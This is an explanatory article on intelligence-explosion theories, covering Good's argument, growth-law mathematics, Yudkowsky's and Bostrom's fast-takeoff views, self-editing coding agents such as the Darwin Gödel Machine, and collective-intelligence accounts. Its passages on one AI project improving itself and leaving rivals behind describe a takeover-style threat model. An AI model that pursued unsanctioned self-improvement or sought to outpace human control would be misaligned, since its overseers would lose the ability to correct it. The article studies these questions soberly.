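# Intelligence explosion: one AI improving itself, or many AI researchers building on each other's work

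## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. How fast progress must be to count is partly a matter of taste. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set the threshold at years of advances compressed into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so this is about as close to a standard definition as the field has. No intelligence explosion had happened when they wrote, in September 2026. AI already wrote most of the code inside the companies that build it, but they judged the productivity gains still too small to set off an explosion.

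### Good's argument

The idea comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
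4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good implied step 4 without stating it. Ord (2026) states it explicitly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

Steps 1 to 3 hold up well. If people built the machine, and the machine designs machines better than people do, then it should be able to improve on their design. The last step is weaker, though Good thought it would follow "unquestionably". Suppose the first successor is 10 percent better than its maker, the next 5 percent better, the next 2.5 percent, with the gain halving every time. Every machine in the line designs a better one, just as Good imagined, but the line never gets more than about 21 percent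 above its starting point. An explosion requires the gains to stay the same size or arrive faster and faster, and the five steps don't guarantee either.

Good also said that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition, but Gizmodo quotes the sentence with it.

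The argument also doesn't specify what improves. Good wrote of designing "better machines", which could mean either a system that rewrites itself or a line of separate successors. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* presents his idea as the first, with each version smarter than the last. Naam (2026), in the sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, describes the second: each generation of AI builds a better successor, and does it faster than the generation before. The designer need not be a single machine either. It could be a research staff that grows as AI gets cheaper to run, or a whole field of science, which gets better at solving problems even in years when no individual scientist gets cleverer. Unlike a program that edits itself, which may need nobody else, a field needs ways for its members to share results and settle who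 is right.

### Self-improvement, compute and efficiency

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI contributing to the development of AI, whether by changing itself or by building a successor. Ord uses the term very broadly, which is more helpful than using it narrowly. His usage covers a company where people still do nearly all the work and one where AI does everything. It also covers runaway gains, gains that only speed up research by some multiple, and gains that quickly fade. RSI in this sense has already begun; for example, AI helps write the code for new AI systems. An intelligence explosion is one possible result of RSI.

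Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is supposed to be, and credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising both the term and the picture of a "seed AI" that sets off the explosion. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give one answer in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might get from roughly human-level ability (AGI) to ability beyond that of large groups of experts (ASI). They take "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, so there need not be a single thing that stays the same from one round to the next.

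Every version of the argument also uses two other terms, *compute* and *algorithmic efficiency*. *Compute* is computing power, which AI developers use to train models, run experiments and run finished models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, warns against treating these uses as one, because a shortage of compute for one can hold up progress while compute for another is plentiful. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. The standard example is AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Estimates collected by Genewein and colleagues show that the compute needed to match its score has since fallen about threefold a year. At that pace, a training run that needs 243 chips today would need only one in five years.

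A gain in algorithmic efficiency works like adding more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly growth of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give about tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute".

Of these, the algorithms matter most for an explosion because they can change quickly. New chips require years of manufacturing and construction, but a developer can use improved software for further research almost immediately. Much of the recent literature is therefore about a *software* intelligence explosion, which Tadepalli defines as a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while the amount of compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

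### The growth law

Many models of the feedback loop boil down to one short equation:

Ȧ = kA^r

Here A is some measure of how capable AI is, and Ȧ is the speed at which A is rising. The constant k sets the general pace. The interesting part is the exponent r, which fixes how much a better AI helps with the next improvement: when A doubles, the speed of progress goes up by a factor of 2^r. (Economists get this exponent from a fuller research equation, in which extra researchers help and ideas get harder to find.)

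Suppose that the first doubling of A takes two years. Everything after that depends on r.

| r | Effect of one doubling of A on the speed of progress | Years taken by successive doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.4 times faster | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 … | about 150 years |
| 1 | 2 times faster | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 20 years |
| 2 | 4 times faster | 2, 1, ½, ¼ … | just under 4 years |

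When r is one half, AI gains more each year than the year before, but the gain shrinks relative to AI's current level, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, infinitely many fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4. Mathematicians call the point where a curve goes to infinity a singularity, which is where the popular term comes from. Any r above 1, even 1.001, eventually produces one.

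The bottom row of the table corresponds to a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. In the model, human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, until AI researchers running on those computers take over the engineering. After one more doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after in six months. The doubling time keeps halving, so computer speed in the model becomes infinite by the end of year four.

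Ord doubts that anybody working on these models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Chan and colleagues argue that it can't, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They take a first doubling of 4.5 months and estimate that each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.39. Progress is then ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the same calculation and reaches infinity soon afterward, in month 19. Chan and colleagues treat that point as where the model breaks down.

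Li and colleagues recall an earlier example. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without the population following the curve.

If r is above 1, the modellers expect a period of such growth before something limits it. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems usually levels off into an S-shaped curve well before any singularity. In the bottom row of the table, even if growth stopped after ten doublings, AI would be about a thousand times more capable, by whatever measure A stands for, in under four years. Growth can also be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Ord shows that if the speed of progress is proportional to A log A, the growth rate rises forever but no singularity arrives. He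 shows the same for any steadily strengthening loop whose generation time, the time one full round takes, cannot fall below some minimum.

It is hard to say confidently whether AI research is above the threshold, because the evidence is thin. Tadepalli fitted a more detailed model to recent data and got an explosion in 49 percent of the simulations. Naam thinks the present loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

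A more basic difficulty is that the law requires A to be a number, and there is no agreed numerical scale for intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. Many models avoid this problem by letting A stand for efficiency, so that a higher A means more AI researchers can run on the same chips. Ord objects that such a model describes a "labour explosion", in which the amount of AI work keeps growing but the AI doing it need not get any smarter.

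### Three routes, three views

In the report that Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and has since revised, Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could improve AI and compare each with a way human abilities have grown.

The report calls changes to an AI's own design the "genetic" route, because code and chip designs act like genes. One example is AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model searches for better programs. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time.

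**Accumulation of reusable knowledge.** This is the counterpart of human culture, and it includes any proof, software tool or set of notes that saves somebody effort later. The report's example is AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Each version's games became training material for the next, until the program played better than any human. Its design stayed the same throughout. Scientific American uses a close relative, AlphaGo Zero, to make Good's self-rewriting machine seem less far-fetched. Under DeepMind's classification, AlphaGo Zero is a poor example of such a machine, because it improved by accumulating experience.

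**Division of labour** lets a group get more done with the same resources, and the group can use what it saves to add members and specialise further. The report's example is that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, however many physics books he owned. Evidence from AI is more limited. Groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often just the same model given different instructions.

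Human genes change slowly, so in recent millennia people have become more capable mainly through culture and the division of labour. Because an AI's design is far easier to change, Genewein and colleagues think design changes could improve AIs much more than genetic changes have improved people. How much more is a central point of dispute between three views of where an intelligence explosion would come from.

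On the **single-system view**, an intelligence explosion would come from one AI improving its own design. Unlike the other two views, this one holds that such a system would need no colleagues once it was good enough at the work. On the **many-minds view**, the explosion would come from many AIs and people building on a growing body of shared knowledge. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) takes this view and argues against looking for a "single, titanic mind", on the grounds that intelligence has always grown out of exchange between different minds. On the **workforce view**, the explosion would come from very many copies of one model doing AI research inside one developer. This view differs from the first in requiring more than one mind, and from the second in not requiring the minds to be different or the knowledge to be shared outside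 the company.

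## One system improving itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for the single-system view at greater length than anyone else, first in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), an essay from that debate, he predicted that AI would at some point make a fast, local jump in capability. The jump would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and it would happen in one place, producing something far smarter than anything else around. He called this "AI go FOOM", and people in the field still use "foom" as slang for it.

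### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky's argument begins with an ordinary problem, such as building a bridge. To solve it, an engineer needs to know, for instance, how gravity works. People gained that knowledge through general methods of inquiry, such as mathematics and science. They invented those methods with brains that were built by natural selection and that run algorithms for memory and vision nobody can observe by introspection.

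Over recorded history, people have learned more and found better ways of learning, but with roughly the same brains as their ancestors.

Suppose somebody asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and start its next job with a slightly better mind. Its everyday programming work is then also the process that designs its mind. Yudkowsky rejected the reply that humanity was already improving itself in this way. Farming fed more inventors and science made them more productive, but neither redesigned the human brain.

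Yudkowsky uses a bond to explain why this matters. A $100 bond pays $10 a year. If you spend the interest, you collect $300 over 30 years, and the total grows in a straight line. If you put each payment into more bonds at the same rate, you earn about $1,645 instead. The first case is y = mt, where y is the money earned, t is time and m is the yearly payment. The second is dy/dt = my, which is the growth law with r equal to 1. Yudkowsky's point was that the future contains a feedback loop that the past didn't, so past trends are a poor guide. He didn't think equations this simple could describe a real self-improving AI.

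Yudkowsky still treated the past as evidence of how hard minds are to improve. Natural selection is a blind and roughly constant process, yet it improved our ancestors' brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and it required a brain only about three times the size expected for a primate of our build. Human culture then produced roughly exponential growth with brains that hardly changed. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a fixed improver can do this well, one that keeps getting better should do far better.

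This is a good argument against the view that intelligence gets steeply harder to improve somewhere below the human level. It is much less informative about what happens above that level, where there is no fossil record. The argument also assumes that selection for intelligence stayed roughly constant, and it may not have. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, grants that this selection probably grew stronger as our ancestors evolved, which could have hidden some diminishing returns.

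### Flatline or foom

Feeding a system's output back into its design doesn't guarantee an explosion, and Yudkowsky gave two examples of programs whose self-improvement soon stopped. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. Running it on its own code might make it 50 percent faster, but only once. EURISKO, an AI program from around 1980, could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for revising rules. It made some useful changes to itself and then stopped making progress.

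He expected any self-improving system either to stall like these or to take off. Steady progress at a pace people could comfortably follow would happen only if improvements got harder at just the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

The 2013 report restates this using k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out at once, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. So the pace depends on both how much each round adds and how long it takes, which is also Ord's point about generation time.

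For AI, k stands for the return on intelligence reinvested in improving intelligence. Yudkowsky sketches what the world would look like at different values:

- **k below 1.** Each gain takes exponentially more work than the last. Even millions of copies of a genius would achieve only a little more than one, and life goes on much as before.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI speeds up the world economy, which keeps growing exponentially but with a shorter doubling time. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
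- **k far above 1, with short rounds.** One system rewrites its software or rents more computers, reinvests the gains at once, and pulls away from everyone.

He admits that nobody understands minds well enough to calculate k as Fermi did for his reactor.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky also listed outcomes that would count against his view, which is rarer in this literature. He said programmers shouldn't be able to push an AI to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then a bit beyond, with the AI improving smoothly throughout and never gaining enough insight into its own workings to set off an intelligence explosion. Developments since then look close to this. Genewein and colleagues report that recent AI has constructed a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming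 language in under two weeks. Yet Chan and colleagues found no intelligence explosion under way in September 2026.

Yudkowsky could reply that he expected the explosion to start when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, and it isn't clear that current systems can. He also did better on a related prediction, that an AI able to do something like biology research would need a general mind that could learn many other jobs. But under his theory, the range between stalling and exploding should be narrow. AI developers seem to have spent several years in it, which should lower our confidence in the theory somewhat.

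### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known formula. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, writes:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of effort going into making the system smarter, weighted by how skilled that effort is. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so the higher it is, the less each unit of effort achieves. Bostrom makes no distinction here between an AI that edits itself and one that designs its own successor.

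The formula is true by definition, according to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that Bostrom gives no units for any of its terms. How fast the system improves therefore depends on how effort and recalcitrance change along the way.

Bostrom describes two phases in the effort that goes into improving the system. At first, nearly all of it comes from outside, from the project's engineers and whatever the project can borrow from the rest of the world. Later the system may reach what he calls the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. From then on, effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence.

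If the system's intelligence, I, is 1 at the crossover and is rising at that point by 1 unit a year, its growth from then on depends entirely on recalcitrance.

| When I doubles, recalcitrance … | Equivalent r in the growth law | I after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| halves | 2 | infinite by the end of year one |
| stays the same | 1 | about 22,000 |
| rises 1.4 times | ½ | 36 |
| doubles | 0 | 11 |

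In the second row, effort grows with intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, which gives exponential growth. In the last row, each doubling of intelligence doubles both the effort applied and the difficulty of further improvement, so the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. The gap between 22,000 and 11 comes entirely from the assumption about recalcitrance. The formula is equivalent to the growth law from the previous section, with r = 1 − p if recalcitrance rises as I to the power p.

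Benthall works out the constant case and the straight-line case, with outside researchers included, and gets the same two patterns. He also wrongly says that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance. Bostrom expects it to rise eventually, once the easy improvements run out, and says that a fast takeoff could happen even if it rose moderately, provided effort grew quickly enough. That condition matters because, after the crossover, if effort is only proportional to intelligence, any steady rise of the kind in the table makes growth slower than exponential. Each doubling would then take longer than the one before, though the takeoff could still be over quickly, because Bostrom thinks that doublings could take seconds in some scenarios.

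His case for a fast takeoff therefore depends on recalcitrance possibly dropping just as AI reaches human level. He suggests that there might be unused resources that a clever enough system could exploit. For example, a machine that reads as well as a ten-year-old, but at computer speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. A program that runs on a single PC could expand thousands of times over for a million dollars.

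A commenter on the *Superintelligence 6* notes asked why anyone would build a human-level AI that hadn't already read most of the internet. Developers did in fact train language models on much of the web long before the models could do research. They also put the available hardware to use. By the estimates Genewein and colleagues cite, the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Some unused resource may remain, but the two that Bostrom describes most vividly, unread text and idle hardware, are mostly gone.

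The crossover may also be further off than it sounds. Grace's notes give the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. If Google's staff spend half a percent of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05 percent of its labour, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. For the loop to matter, an AI project has to supply most of the inputs to its own improvement, and very few projects of any kind do that.

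Benthall makes a similar point about what a system can do alone. A system can improve its predictions by making its calculations more accurate, but only until they are perfectly accurate, or by making them faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. Beyond that it needs better data or more machines, which it has to get from outside. This makes it look unlikely that a sealed-off machine could reach superintelligence just by thinking, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Yudkowsky had already granted that physics sets limits, and argued that limits far above the human brain would leave plenty of room for one.

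### Why one mind might beat many

The argument so far applies equally well to a population of AIs. To conclude that a single system would drive the intelligence explosion, one must also show that a single system has an advantage over many.

Yudkowsky's evidence includes a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World", a team of over 50,000 people who discussed the position online and voted on each move. About 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played much better than its strongest member could have alone, but Kasparov still won, after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky concludes that brains joined only by speech waste most of their combined power, a point he put more bluntly in the 2008 debate when he said that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human. In his view, a single large mind would avoid this waste, which arises because a person who studies a position for hours can't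 copy the resulting understanding into a hundred other heads.

Two facts weaken the chess evidence. Yudkowsky later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the World's discussion during the game, and most of the 5,000 voters were far weaker players than Kasparov. A team of 5,000 Kasparovs would be a fairer test. Such a team is possible with AI, because a developer can run as many copies of a skilled model as its chips allow. So any group of AIs that can share what they learn directly also has some of a single system's advantage over human groups.

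Another claimed advantage is that a self-improving system can immediately use each improvement to search for the next. Natural selection couldn't use *Homo erectus* to plan further mutations. Yudkowsky compares an investment that multiplies your money by 100 in a year with one that multiplies it by 1.001 in an hour. The second, reinvested every hour, multiplies your money by more than 6,000 in a year. For the same reason, he expects an AI to favor rewriting its code over building chip factories, even if the factories would help more in the end.

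An AI could also improve itself by changing its own code. Nobody can install a better memory in a human brain, but an AI is software that a computer can read and change. This kind of self-improvement was easier to picture in 2008 than it is now, because the abilities of a modern language model lie mostly in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Even with a complete copy of its weights, a model might have little ability to work out which ones to change. To improve them, developers generally have to train the model further or train a new one. Both take compute and time, so the gain may be large but won't be immediate.

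None of this would keep the explosion within one project if rivals could copy each improvement as it appeared. Yudkowsky argues that large enough returns would still let the leader win. A seven-day lead is ordinarily trivial, but it is enough to win outright if the last few days before superintelligence bring more progress than all the years before them. Ord likewise expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that returns will be large, so it can't be used to show that they will be. By 2013, Yudkowsky had noticed that sharing methods made open-source chess programs improve faster, and he no longer thought it unthinkable that many AIs would take off together.

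### Programs that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky thought that an explosion could start with a machine much less capable than Good's "ultraintelligent" one, because natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding. He guessed that the threshold lies somewhere between an improved optimising compiler and many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. That range is so wide that working examples are interesting even when they are far from superhuman.

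Companies tend to use "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly than Ord does. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic said recursively self-improving systems did not yet exist but could arrive before most institutions are ready for them.

The best-known program that edits itself is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. (A Gödel machine is an older, theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. This one runs a test instead.) It begins with a single coding agent: a language model plus the ordinary software that gives it instructions and tools. It then repeats these steps:

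1. Pick an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far. Agents with high scores and few descendants have the best chance, but any of them can be picked.
2. Look through the records of tasks the agent failed, and propose a change that might have helped.
3. Have the agent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming problems, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

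After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and requests from software projects. The first agent had solved 20 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started writing several solutions to a problem and picking the best.

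These are real improvements that the agents made to their own code, but the language model's weights stayed frozen throughout. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the system improved its working methods but not its brain, as he said people had done for thousands of years. The agents also couldn't edit the rules for picking parents or keeping the archive. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues loosened a similar restriction by letting the system change the procedure that generates its changes.

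We can't tell from the scores whether this sort of self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. A gain of thirty percentage points in 80 rounds averages less than half a point per round, and any curve must eventually flatten on a test with a maximum of 100 percent. A sign of an explosion beginning would be later agents getting better at *making improvements*, which is a different skill from fixing bugs. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) that an agent's own test score is an unreliable guide to how good its descendants will be, and they got better results by judging agents on their descendants. A frozen model probably also limits how far the agents can improve, since better tools can only draw out abilities that the model already has.

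The archive fits poorly with the single-system view, because the improvement came from a population of agents, even though one agent scored highest in the end. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the archive and let only the newest agent modify itself, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture, progress was far worse. A lone agent is stuck with any bad change it makes, whereas an archive lets the search go back to an older agent and try another direction. The best agent's ancestors included some that scored worse than their own parents.

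Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in 2013. One of the starting points he listed was a "soup of self-modifying systems" scored by a program, in which one cascade of improvements eventually fails to level off. The archive is also a collective only in a weak sense, because its agents all run on the same language model, they don't talk to one another, and each new agent inherits from a single parent. If two agents discover different useful tricks, the design has no way to combine them.

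## Many minds building on each other's work

People often combine each other's discoveries. If one village works out a better knot and another finds a tougher fibre, both can soon have a better fishing net without either having to invent it from scratch. On the many-minds view, most of what we call human intelligence built up this way, and AI's intelligence will too.

### The ratchet and the collective brain

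The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this build-up the cultural *ratchet*, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. People keep each gain and pass it on, so nobody has to rediscover it. They can also contribute without understanding the whole system. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without knowing what the accounting system did for the economy.

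The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls a society that learns like this a "collective brain". On this account, inventions come mostly from people copying, improving and recombining what others already know. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares the individual inventor to a neuron, since a thought needs neurons but not any particular one. A society's inventiveness then depends on how much its members mix, how accurately they copy and how varied their ideas are.

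Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned part of this into a model. Each of N people learns a skill by copying the most skilled person around. Copying is unreliable, so most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few end up better through luck or experiment. The best of them becomes the next teacher. The average skill then changes in each round by

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

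α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, β is how widely the learners' results vary, and ε is a constant of about 0.58. Copying errors lower skill by α. The other term raises it, because the more people try, the better the luckiest of them will do. Skill improves only if N is larger than e^(α/β − ε), so small populations can keep easy skills but lose hard ones. If α is three times β, 12 learners are enough, but five times requires 84 and nine times about 4,550.

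The logarithm also means that doubling the population adds the same amount to the pace of improvement, whether it grows from ten to twenty or from one million to two million. Population growth is therefore a rather weak way to produce an explosion. In this model, a large population helps more with keeping difficult skills than with improving faster.

### Islands, paper planes and totem poles

Henrich built the model to explain the apparent loss of tools and skills in Tasmania. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off from Australia. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while the Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Earlier Tasmanians also seem to have had more. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago,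 one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools from later than about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argues that the sea reduced the number of people Tasmanians could learn from, leaving too few to sustain the harder skills.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject this in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They accept only one clear loss, bone points, which are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, the Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If a shrinking population loses its hardest skills first, the Tasmanians should have lost those skills before bone points. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) left the details of Tasmania for a separate paper and said in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little in the theory depends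 on them. They may be right about the theory, but its most famous example is in doubt.

Henrich and colleagues had a better answer to another criticism. Vaesen and colleagues pointed out that people in small societies learn largely from their parents, and that population size stops mattering in a model where everyone learns only from parents. Henrich and colleagues replied that a little copying of experts is enough to restore the effect. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, p multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, which slows change but leaves the threshold the same.

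The Pacific islands make a cleaner test because an island has an obvious boundary. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared fishing gear across ten island groups from around the time of early European contact. In Ridley's account of the scoring, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit, and a baited bamboo crab trap with 16 working parts counted as 16. Islands with fewer people had simpler gear.

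Ten island groups is a small sample, and results from elsewhere are mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival explanation, such as how risky the environment was. Six found no effect of population. The support comes mainly from societies that produce their own food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used census counts, when the number of people who share information is what matters. On a continent, a band of 50 may learn from thousands of neighbours. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

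In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who can see whose work. In one of the best-known experiments of this kind, run by Maxime Derex and colleagues in 2013, 366 people (according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*) learned to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Derex and colleagues concluded that larger groups did better, but Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups did worse. In a later experiment, paper planes flew farther over successive generations when each person had one predecessor's plane to learn from, but not when each had two or four. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, which reports this result, suggests that the extra planes overloaded people's working memory. AIs may be less prone to such overload.

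In the most useful experiment for this debate, Derex and Boyd (2015, *The foundations of the human cultural niche*) had 300 students play a computer game. Players had 45 minutes to combine six basic materials into tools, use the tools to cut and decorate logs, and stack the logs into a totem pole. Some worked alone, and others could see what their group had made. Derex and Boyd also ran bots that combined materials at random.

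| Players | Share who built a totem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Lone bot | 0% | 51 |
| Six bots sharing discoveries | almost 0% | 99 |
| Lone human | 18% | 181 |
| Six humans who saw others' inventions but not the recipes | 65% | 654 |
| Three humans sharing everything | 70% | 774 |
| Two partly connected groups of three humans | 100% | 1,275 |
| Six humans sharing everything | 87% | 1,461 |

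Some of the groups' advantage comes from copying whichever member gets lucky. If each of six lone players has an 18 percent chance of building a totem, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of them will, and the other five could then copy it. But luck alone can't explain the scores, because the average member of a fully connected group of six scored higher than the best of the 60 lone players, who got 1,250. Group members were clearly building on each other's inventions.

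The comparison is a little unfair to the lone players, because a group of six does six times as much work. Someone playing alone for four and a half hours might have closed much of the gap. This matters more for AI than for people, since a developer can run one AI for longer or on faster chips.

### Small steps, civilisation and services

Robin Hanson brought this way of thinking to AI in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that a powerful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones build up across a large community of makers and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse. Engelbart planned to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and so on. The tools were years ahead of their time, yet the laboratory never pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI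 projects also to depend on innovations that others had made and would mostly share.

Genewein and colleagues attribute the past decade's gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms largely to many incremental changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs.

But one fast AI could make ten thousand small improvements by itself. To rule that out, Hanson must also assume that the knowledge is scattered, so that no single project can gather enough of it. That was a safe assumption about most practical knowledge in 2008. It is less safe now that language models train on much of what people have written, though many of the methods firms use are never published online.

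Hanson expected rapid change. In a 2008 article, *Economics of the Singularity*, he divided economic history into periods of roughly steady growth. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of that size would make it double within weeks or months. So he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would leave everybody else behind, and less about whether growth could become explosive.

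François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, was more sceptical. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that most of an individual's abilities come from their surroundings. A person who grew up in the wild would have no language or mathematics. Very high intelligence also doesn't reliably lead to great achievements. Richard Feynman, for example, reported an IQ of 126, about the same as many little-known scientists. Chollet concluded that self-improvement happens in civilisation rather than in any single brain. He added that civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years without an explosion, because each gain runs into new bottlenecks.

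Chollet's point about surroundings is true of people, but it proves less than he wanted. Human brains are much more like one another than like a chimpanzee's, and a chimpanzee raised in a human home still doesn't learn physics. Surroundings explain a lot of the variation among similar brains, but an AI that rewrote its own design might not stay similar to other minds.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler proposed an alternative to a single self-improving AI. He pointed out that AI research consists of tasks such as gathering data, designing models and testing them. Developers can automate these tasks one by one, using separate AI services that each do a bounded job. These services can then help build better ones, including better services for AI research. This recursive improvement could be very fast, and it doesn't require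 an AI that wants to improve itself or even one that has a lasting self.

Drexler's argument shows that a single self-improving agent isn't necessary. He was less accurate about what the services would look like, since today's "specialists" are often one general model given different instructions. AI services might not stay separate either. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AIs working together closely enough, for instance in a fully automated company, could form a "group agent" with goals that none of its members has. Whether we then had many minds or one would be partly a matter of definition.

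### The argument from earlier leaps

Evans and colleagues make the boldest version of the case. They count several past "intelligence explosions" and say that each came from a new kind of social unit rather than a better individual brain. Primates grew more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. Evans and colleagues see language models as the next step because they learn from the record of all this.

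Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to involve eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and merge the results. Evans and colleagues want designers of these groups to draw on research into human teams and to constrain the agents with rules and roles like those of courts and markets.

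They also write that the explosion is "already here", in today's reasoning models and in people's daily work with AI. This stretches the term, since an active society of agents could exist without speeding up AI research.

The historical argument also has a weakness. For primates, Evans and colleagues rely on the "social brain hypothesis", which links larger social groups to larger brains. If that is right, living in groups created the pressure that produced better individual brains. The later steps fit their claim much better, since brains changed little between the first writing and the first computer. But people had no way to redesign a brain during that time, so every leap had to be social. We can't infer from that record what happens once the brain is software.

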